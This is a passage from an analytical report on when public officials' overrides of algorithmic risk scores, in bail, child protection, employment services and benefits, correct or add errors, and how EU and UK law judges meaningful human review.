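In the first two studies, it made no clear difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. In the third, civil servants followed the score less often when it came from the algorithm. So none of the studies found a general automation bias. Roughly nine in ten participants departed from the score, compared with about one in a hundred cases in Poland. But the experiment placed contrary evidence beside every score, and participants had no caseload and did not answer to a supervisor. They had also read that the score was 95 per cent accurate, so departing from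 it was not necessarily good judgement. Most gave a written evaluation more weight than the score, regardless of who or what produced the score.

The second study also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Participants followed the score in 12.3 per cent of these cases and in 8.6 per cent when the name was Dutch. This difference is significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an effect in the predicted direction alone.

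Most of the difference came from participants who thought consultants had produced the score, for whom the figures were 12.9 per cent and 6.2 per cent. For those who thought an algorithm had produced it, they were 11.6 per cent and 10.6 per cent. The experiment was too small to show whether the bias differed between the two sources, so it does not prove that software reduces it. But it also provides little evidence that people apply stereotypes particularly when they follow software.

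In the third study the pattern reversed, and civil servants were less likely to let the teacher with the Moroccan surname go. They answered a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them of foreign descent, and had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the participants mentioned this case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

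Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Their explanation fits the results for the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms. Among them, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. However, participants may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. The study cannot separate these two explanations, or show how long any effect of the scandal lasted.

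### Fear of blame

Fear of blame is a common explanation for why officials follow recommendations. AlgorithmWatch reports that Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In Kentucky, a recommendation of lenient bail may have protected judges from blame. A field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg suggests that a prediction can instead expose officials to blame they would otherwise have escaped.

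Fribourg's employment service used software to predict how long each new job seeker would take to find work, so that it could identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 3,183 job seekers and their 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. Each caseworker first recorded her own estimate, then saw the software's prediction for a randomly chosen half of her cases, so any systematic difference between the halves would be due to seeing the prediction.

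The predictions made caseworkers more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people predicted to find work quickly. These people then left unemployment sooner, with no sign of lower earnings afterwards. Second meetings within a month did not become more likely for people predicted to stay unemployed for a long time, whom the service had wanted to help. Caseworkers did not clearly change how often they imposed sanctions, assigned people to programmes or required job applications.

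Arni and Körtner explain this with a model of blame. When someone stays unemployed for a long time, a supervisor usually cannot tell whether the caseworker did too little or the case was hard. If the software predicted a quick return to work, the caseworker can less convincingly say that the case was hard. Suppose the supervisor expects each person to find a job within the predicted time. If the software predicts 80 days, a caseworker who expects the search to take 100 days must shorten it by 20 per cent to meet the target, which may be possible with an extra meeting. If she expects 300 days, she must shorten it by 73 per cent and may decide that the effort is pointless. If the software predicts 200 days and she expects 100, she can meet the target without doing anything extra.

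The results fit this model. Meetings increased most where both the software and the caseworker expected a short spell of unemployment. Without the software's prediction, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, so a general habit of favouring easy cases cannot explain the change.

But the experiment tested the effect of showing predictions, and blame is only an interpretation of that effect. The model assumes that supervisors saw the predictions and used them to judge staff, but Arni and Körtner did not vary or measure this. They also lacked data on which job seekers the caseworkers thought would benefit most from a meeting. Some caseworkers might instead have concluded from a prediction that one more meeting would be enough to get a person into work.

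The software also predicted poorly, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own estimates. This makes the change in behaviour more troubling, because caseworkers shifted their effort in response to predictions that contained almost no information. An override rate would not have shown this change, since the software made no recommendations and caseworkers remained free to decide.

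### Workload, identity, understanding and managers

The evidence for the other common explanations comes mainly from interviews with officials. None of these studies experimentally changed officials' workload, managers, professional identity or understanding of the tool.

AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason Polish clerks rarely changed a profile. Busy officials tend to choose whatever finishes a case sooner, so this explanation is plausible where accepting the output is the quickest option. Where the procedure makes following a tool slower, workload can instead lead officials to ignore it. In Pennsylvania, a judge who followed the recommendation had to order a report that could take 60 days or more, while the defendant might be waiting in jail. Probation officers feared having to produce many more reports than they had the staff to write.

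Professional identity appears most clearly among judges. One told Pruss that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine of the 15 said judges dislike being told what to do, although none of the nine thought this applied to themselves. Yet most said they complied with sentencing guidelines, and many wanted more data when passing sentence. Even some who were enthusiastic about other risk assessments did not find this one useful. Pruss therefore treats distrust and pride as secondary. The more common complaint was that the tool gave judges no useful information, since nearly half had a low opinion of the reports it recommended.

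The Douglas County transcripts contain no sign that caseworkers saw the score as a threat to their authority. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may be because caseworkers have shorter tenures and a weaker position than judges. They did not test this, and the difference could also come from how the county introduced the tool.

The role of understanding is harder to assess because it could be a cause or an effect of how people use a tool. In Snow's interviews, people who blended the tool with their own judgement could usually name its data sources and explain roughly how it worked, while those who ignored it often could not. But people with the same training on the same tool differed widely in how well they understood it. People who find a tool useful may make the effort to learn about it, and those who don't may stop paying attention.

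Training alone was not enough in Douglas County. Every caseworker had received three hours of it, yet some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant. Knowing more also does not necessarily make officials more willing to follow a tool. The Dutch civil servants who knew that public bodies used algorithms were the ones who followed the algorithm less than the consultants, perhaps because they knew about the scandal.

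In Poland, the computer's result was the final decision in many local offices and one part of a broader assessment in others. AlgorithmWatch attributes such differences to local organisational culture. *How context matters* (2025), a mixed-methods study of the same system, identifies four kinds of influence on how well staff could supervise it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. On this account, a clerk who accepts a bad profile may be responding sensibly to her office's rules and priorities rather than showing a cognitive bias.

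Supervisors can get staff to do the paperwork a tool requires. In Fribourg, caseworkers had to fill in a questionnaire for the software after the first meeting. They found it cumbersome and largely refused until supervisors made it almost compulsory. It is less clear that an instruction can make staff take a prediction seriously. Snow interviewed two practitioners who used the same tool and knew that its data were out of date. One had complained repeatedly without result and ignored the tool. The other had joined a pilot to improve the data and kept using the tool, asking partner organisations for current information two weeks before each meeting. Two people are too few to show that listening to complaints changes how staff use a tool, but an agency could test this by inviting some teams to help correct the data before others.

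## Do overrides correct mistakes or add new ones?

An official who overrides the software's recommendation may correct a mistake or make a new one. Whether an office gains from its overrides depends on how often the software is wrong and how well officials can tell when it is.

### How many bad overrides cancel out the good ones

Suppose every decision is a yes or a no, so overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates an error. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that officials override) and f the false override rate (the share of right ones they override). As a share of all cases, officials leave e(1 − c) wrong by accepting bad recommendations and make (1 − e)f wrong by rejecting good ones. The final share of errors is therefore e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Without overrides it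 would be e, so overriding reduces errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f.

The table applies this to two groups of officials. Each group handles 1,000 cases, 100 of which have wrong recommendations, and catches 40 per cent of those errors.

| | False override rate of 5% | False override rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that officials accept | 60 | 60 |
| Right recommendations that officials override | 45 | 18 |
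| Errors at the end | 105 | 78 |
| Override rate | 8.5% | 5.8% |

The first group overrides more often and makes more errors than it would have by accepting every recommendation. At a false override rate of about 4.4 per cent, overriding would leave the number of errors unchanged. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides reject a wrong recommendation.

Overrides are less likely to reduce the total number of errors when the software is more accurate. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the officials in the second group are as careful as before. They catch eight of the wrong recommendations but override about 20 right ones, so the group ends with about 32 errors instead of the 20 it would have had without overrides.

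A count of errors also treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose that all 100 wrong recommendations refuse eligible people, and that each refusal does three times as much harm as paying someone who does not qualify. The first group turns 40 of these refusals into payments, which prevents as much harm as 120 wrong payments would cause, but it also makes 45 wrong payments. Its overrides therefore reduce total harm even though they increase the number of errors.

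Agencies seldom know any of these rates, so researchers have to estimate whether overriding helps. To do that, they first have to choose what counts as a mistake.

### Bail judges and the algorithm

Mistakes are easier to define in bail decisions than in most public services. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before trial. An algorithm scores both risks from 1 to 6 and recommends detention for anyone who scores 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of cases.

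The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

A judge may override because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who set the algorithm's threshold, or because she disagrees about which defendants are risky. Only the second kind of override tests her skill at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with the misconduct they would expect among the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

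The selective labels problem arises here because she probably detained some of the low-scoring 80. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so her colleagues saw similar defendants, and some of these judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that among judges who released 90 per cent of the low-scoring group, 14 per cent of those released committed misconduct, and that among judges who released 95 per cent, the figure was 14.5 per cent. Extending this trend to a 100 per cent release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 15 per cent for the whole group. If 17 per cent of the judge's own 80 commit misconduct, her choices have added two percentage points.

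The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 per cent, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98 per cent, if none would have. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extrapolated in several different ways, and when they tested missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime separately.

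On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares of judges in the later journal version. A judge can make many good overrides and still do worse than the algorithm overall, so the result does not mean that 90 per cent of overrides were wrong.

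The better judges overrode about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants, so counting overrides would not have identified them. These judges also resembled their colleagues in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The better judges seem to differ from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. After hearing a case in which a person on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, the weaker judges detained many more low-risk defendants, with no detectable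 change in misconduct. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the method estimates the share of better judges more reliably than it identifies which judges are better.

The judges had few chances to learn anything useful beyond the written report. They generally decided before the hearing. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant no questions. Officials who can question an applicant or examine original documents might do better, as tax inspectors in Senegal did when choosing firms to audit.

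Public pressure did not improve the judges' overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Child protection software is often designed for goals that differ from those of the officials who use it. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges what the statute defines as abuse. Staff have discretion over most other reports, which mainly concern neglect, and the tool is for these decisions.

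According to an April 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, staff without the tool investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and dropped one in four of the highest-risk ones. They could look up a family's records but had too little time to make sense of them.

A call screener now takes the report, checks the records and runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted two outcomes for each child, a new report and removal from home, and displayed the highest score for any child in the family. The county later stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The current version predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years.

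For the highest and lowest scores, the screener sees the name of a protocol instead of a number, and the software presets the decision. The table shows the rules in the county's 2024 summary.

| | High-risk protocol | Low-risk protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 18 to 20 | 1 to 12 |
| Children in the family | At least one under 16 | All aged 7 or older |
| Preset decision | Investigate | Do not investigate |

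Supervisors can change either preset decision, and the county says that they do so regularly. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) describes an earlier version in which a supervisor had to explicitly approve dropping a high-risk report but not investigating a low-risk one. The low-risk protocol was also narrower then, covering only scores below 11 in families with no child under 12. It applied to 4 per cent of reports at first, so the current, wider rule probably presets "do not investigate" for more families.

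The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so her findings are a fairly independent check on the screening decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use.

### Two and a half years of wrong scores

A technical fault showed how staff respond to bad scores. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the software could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the original databases. The county fixed the fault in February 2019.

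*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated from corrected data. It used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that included the tool's launch. The tool clearly influenced staff, who investigated about 45 per cent of all reports both before and after the launch, but went from investigating 58 per cent to 71 per cent of those that met the rule for a "mandatory" investigation on the corrected data.

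Even so, staff did not simply follow the displayed score. They investigated almost 60 per cent of reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15 that was too low, compared with around 30 per cent when a score in that range was correct or too high. They investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory flag at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points.

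The investigators' findings suggest that these were good decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only about 15 per cent of the rest. However, nobody investigated the reports that staff dropped, so there is no way to count from this study the children whom staff missed.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode 43 per cent of the mandatory flags that reports carried by mistake and investigated the other 57 per cent. They overrode 34 per cent of all mandatory flags, although each override needed a supervisor's approval.

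If a correct flag counts as a right recommendation, these figures suggest that the overrides added more errors than they corrected. For errors to fall, more than half of the overrides would have had to reject wrong flags. Half of the overrides equals 17 per cent of all flagged reports. Staff overrode 43 per cent of wrong flags, so about 40 per cent of all flags would have had to be wrong to reach that level. The true share was probably much lower, because most of the wrong scores were too low.

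But a correct flag does not always mean that a visit is needed. It means that the family's history resembles that of families who later lost a child to foster care. A visit may still be unnecessary if the agency investigated the family a month earlier, or if the caller reported nothing that counts as neglect. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore do not treat every departure from a correct score as a mistake.

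Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, examined differences between staff using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. The 11 senior screeners had done the job before the tool existed, while the 16 junior ones had always worked with it. Another 49 were mostly temporary staff. Senior screeners recommended more investigations at every score. Each extra point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones, or about 15 and 21 percentage points across the whole scale.

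De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that earlier experience without a tool might help staff notice wrong scores. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear evidence of this, since junior screeners adjusted for scores that were too low about as well as senior ones. Across all staff, and with other features of the report held constant, a score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points compared with a correct score of the same size, while a score that was too high lowered the chance by less than 4 points. Staff may have found exaggerated scores harder to spot, or preferred an unnecessary visit to a missed danger.

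### Whether the tool widened or narrowed racial gaps

Research on race in Allegheny County appears contradictory because studies compare different things. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares staff who have the tool with the tool acting alone, by calculating what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk and no others.

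| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, 2016–18 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

By this calculation, staff removed more than half of the gap that the tool would have produced. Unlike the bail study, this comparison does not hold the total constant, and staff investigated fewer children overall, which tends to shrink a gap. But the lower total alone explains little of the reduction, because cutting both of the tool's rates by the same proportion, to bring the white rate down to 43.1 per cent, would still have left a gap of about 15 points.

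Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to act alone. They compared staff decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020, and estimated that it reduced the racial gap in investigations by 19 per cent. Among families with the same score, the gap fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46 per cent. Racial gaps in later case openings and removals also narrowed. Rittenhouse's colleagues Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped to build the tool and still work with the county.

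These findings are compatible. Staff treated Black and white families differently before the tool arrived, the tool would have produced a larger gap on its own, and staff using the tool may have produced a smaller gap than either alone. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the simple before-and-after figures in the table show hardly any change. A smaller gap also does not prove that decisions improved. If Black children in the data faced more danger, equal investigation rates would leave some of them unprotected. Rittenhouse and colleagues say they did not assess whether narrowing the gap made children better off.

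Cheng and Chouldechova also found that, while the fault lasted, staff were 3.5 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children with the same displayed score. This difference almost vanished once the researchers accounted for the fault, which had inflated white children's scores more often than Black children's. Staff who correctly discounted the inflated scores could therefore have looked biased to anyone who saw only the displayed scores.

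The same data do not establish whether staff using the tool made fewer mistakes than the tool alone would have. In their first analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff with the tool for 46.5 per cent. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool alone and 50.4 per cent for staff with the tool.

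Cleaner data would still not show whether overrides correct mistakes or add new ones. The first version of the tool predicted removals and new reports, and a child is less likely to be removed if nobody investigates. A decision not to investigate can therefore look right partly because it made removal less likely. Screeners were also trying to judge whether the current report needed a visit, so Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on the tool's targets to rating a player at a game they are "not actually playing".

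### A trial that counted injuries

A better test would measure harm to children whether or not their families were investigated. Grimon and Mills (2025) did this in *Better Together?*, a randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, screening teams could see scores for only some of the 4,681 children, chosen at random. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The tool gave the same kind of score as Allegheny's but did not recommend an action, and teams were free to ignore it.

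Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, a fall of 0.03 from an average of 0.17 per child. If the tool had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about seven times in 100, so the evidence is suggestive. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit gave slightly stronger evidence.

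Teams with scores chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than those whom teams without scores decided not to investigate. Since no one investigated either group after the first report, the difference probably came from better choices. Among the children they visited, investigators found injuries in about 11 per cent of those chosen by teams with scores and 6 per cent of those chosen by the other teams.

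This is probably because the score summarised the family's history and left the team more time to think about the new report, which the software did not use. Teams' notes referred more often to custody and to changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. In the transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, a high score changed only two decisions, but the Larimer trial suggests that a score can also matter by changing what a team discusses.

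In this trial, using the score correctly often meant departing from it. Before the trial began, trainers told staff that a child with a long history could have a high score even though the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The team should not investigate such a report, but it must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a low score.

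The trial shows more about teams with the tool than about the tool alone. An algorithm-only group was not legally or practically possible, so Grimon and Mills estimated how one would have performed. They concluded that teams with the tool would have done better than the algorithm alone, but this conclusion rests on modelling instead of random assignment. Hospital records also miss abuse that never leads to a hospital visit.

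The findings on inequality are weaker. When teams could not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. The gap largely disappeared when teams had the tool, but the trial included only 170 Black children. The gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also roughly halved, though these changes could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these changes because of a statistical software error, which Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

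A similar tool elsewhere had more modest effects. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where teams could see scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. They analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, and one report could produce several records.

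The tool made teams less likely to investigate low-risk reports and more likely to assign investigated families to a gentler assessment. It did not change decisions about higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time. Staff may have returned to old habits, or they may have learned when the score was useful. The study mainly measured decisions, so it cannot show whether the early changes or the later return to normal was better for children.

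### Who needs help and who benefits from it

Bail judges and the algorithm were meant to predict the same thing, but in employment services an accurate prediction can still lead to a poor decision. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied an algorithm at the Swedish Public Employment Service that predicts how likely each jobseeker is to find work. It recommends support programmes, such as coaching or training, for those least likely to find work, and independent job search for the rest. Caseworkers can depart from the recommendation but must record a reason.

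The service aims both to help those most in need and to raise employment as much as possible. These goals can conflict, as in this invented example with one programme place.

| Jobseeker | Chance of finding work without the programme | Chance with the programme | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of work for six years | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
| Former factory worker who needs a certificate | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
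| Newly qualified nurse | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

An algorithm that ranks people by need gives the place to the first jobseeker. A caseworker who gives it to the factory worker departs from a correct prediction but raises the expected number of people in work from 1.32 to 1.50. Whether this override is a mistake depends on which goal the agency puts first. The two goals always lead to the same choice only if the gain from a programme falls steadily as a person's chance of finding work without it rises. Rambjer thinks this is unlikely to hold for everyone.

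Rambjer tested whether caseworkers made such trades well, using data from 2022 and the method that Angelova and colleagues had developed for bail decisions. The booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random. She first measured how well caseworkers directed programme places to people in need. If they did this well, the people left to search on their own should be those who find work easily. So for each caseworker, she compared employment among these people with an estimate of what it would have been if the algorithm had filled the same share of programme places.

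Caseworkers did 1.3 percentage points (2.2 per cent) worse than the algorithm, and only 20 per cent of them outperformed it. Nobody can observe how people in programmes would have fared outside those programmes, so this result also relies on extrapolation from caseworkers who left more people to search on their own.

Rambjer found that people assigned to caseworkers who overrode the algorithm more often were less likely to have a job later. This is evidence against a possibility that the previous measure leaves open, that caseworkers were choosing some people with less need because they would benefit more. Those choices should have raised employment overall. The comparison assumes that these caseworkers did not affect jobseekers in other ways. That is plausible because they only assessed and assigned people, while private providers helped with job search and another unit did the monitoring.

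Poor prediction does not seem to be the whole explanation. When caseworkers rejected a programme because they thought the person would find work soon, those people found jobs more often than would be expected from a random choice. Rambjer infers that caseworkers were also pursuing other aims, though the data do not show what these were. Some may have succeeded in choosing people who would benefit more from a programme over people in greater need. When caseworkers did worse than the algorithm at reaching people in need, employment was higher among the people they sent to programmes. But overall employment was higher under caseworkers who were better at reaching people in need.

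Rambjer also found that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often, relative to people born in Sweden, than their chances of finding work justified. Caseworkers reduced this bias by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes, but employment then fell among the Swedish-born and stayed the same among immigrants.

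## When does the law treat an official's power to override as real?

An official's part in a decision can change which legal rules apply, whether or not she improves the decision. If software alone refuses the cleaner's claim, European data protection law restricts the refusal as an automated decision. Most of those restrictions do not apply if an official decides with the software's help. An agency therefore has a reason to keep an official in the process even if she never changes anything, so the law needs a way to distinguish officials who make decisions from those who only approve the software's result.

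### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects for them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), treated this as a general ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's rights. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception.

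The article does not define "solely". Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, used almost the same test for British public law in a lecture, *AI and Public Law* (2025). In the invented benefits office, an official who needs a team leader's approval for every override lacks authority. She lacks competence if nobody has told her that the earnings register can be weeks out of date, and she has not considered all the relevant data if she sees only a summary with the old wage.

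Routinely accepting software's recommendations can also count against an agency. Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, summarised early guidance from the ICO, the British regulator. Under this guidance, reviewers had to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding the software. If they routinely agreed with it and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, their decisions might count as solely automated. Frequent agreement is not itself a fault, since a careful official with accurate software will agree most of the time. But an agency that records reasons only when staff reject a recommendation, as the Home Office does in IPIC, has little evidence that they considered the ones they accepted.

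Regulators have an easier task when nobody reviewed the decision. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about 825 million euros for automatically blocking drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed.

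### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

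The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automatic. The remaining condition was that the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Since the banks drew "strongly" on the score, producing it was already an automated decision under Article 22.

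The court also wanted to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing. She could not get one from the bank either, because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA arrives at a score.

An official who almost always accepts a recommendation is in much the same position as the bank. If a regional agency runs the software and benefits officials refuse 98 of every 100 claims it recommends refusing, the ruling suggests that the recommendation is already the decision, and that an official's signature does not take it outside Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the case this way, because people may have taken part but followed the scores almost every time. However, the court did not examine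 how bank staff reviewed applications. It relied on the German court's description of what banks did (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

An agency's overall override rate cannot settle whether its officials' power to override is real, because it combines overridden grants with overridden refusals. Suppose the software recommends granting 900 claims and refusing 100, and officials override 50 recommendations, a rate of 5 per cent. If all 50 are refusals, officials reverse half of the proposed refusals, and it is hard to argue that a proposed refusal decides the case. If all 50 are grants, every proposed refusal becomes an actual refusal, as with a low SCHUFA score.

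The ruling is harder to apply where the same agency runs the software and makes the decision. The applicant can then ask that agency about both, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The court also set no figure for how strongly people must rely on a score, and it did not discuss officials who follow a recommendation because they independently reached the same view. Still, an agency whose staff changed just under 1 per cent of results, as Polish job centres did, would need to explain why they changed so few.

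A public body that cannot show that its officials' review is meaningful can still use the software if legislation authorises automated decisions, provided that people can obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. The CJEU added that such legislation must require sound statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and protection against discrimination. The public body can therefore improve the review or ask the legislature to authorise decisions without it.

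### The power to disregard, override or reverse

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act differs from Article 22 of the GDPR by making human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. These include software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, and some systems used in policing, migration and the courts.

Providers must design these systems so that an overseer can decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output". This covers bypassing the system as well as overriding it, and "reverse" suggests that an official can undo a result she has already accepted. If the Act applied in Britain, IPIC's five-day limit on reversing an accepted removal case would be hard to reconcile with this wording. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation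 bias. The agency must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, though none of these duties requires overseers to catch a minimum share of errors.

A rule that allows overrides in only one direction would be a difficult case. In VioGén, Spanish police could raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. The Act classifies tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim as high-risk, and an officer who cannot lower the level cannot fully override it. But the duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so the police could argue that a one-way rule is a proportionate way to protect women.

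Article 14 also does little for case selection. An official can reject an output, but the article gives her no right to open cases out of queue order. Some public-sector software may fall outside the Act, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Dutch rule engine Avola could be one such system.

The oversight duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 but left the duties themselves unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly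 cosmetic and gave Brussels more time.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, which came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

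British law now generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects, which EU law bans unless an exception applies. British law sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO described the change as moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

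An official's involvement can therefore leave the applicant with fewer safeguards. The office owes the cleaner all four if the refusal of her claim was solely automated. As Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, it owes her none of them under Article 22C if an official was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the result. She would keep any ordinary right of appeal.

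The ICO explained what it means by "meaningful" in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The table applies the ICO's five criteria to the invented office.

| What the official needs | How the office could fall short |
|---|---|
| To review the decision at a point when this can affect it | She reads the file after the refusal has taken effect |
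| The ability to influence the outcome | Her screen offers only "confirm" |
| Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Only a team leader can change "refuse" to "grant" |
| Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Nobody has told her how old the register data can be |
| To take the relevant data and factors into account | She sees the summary but not the dismissal letter |

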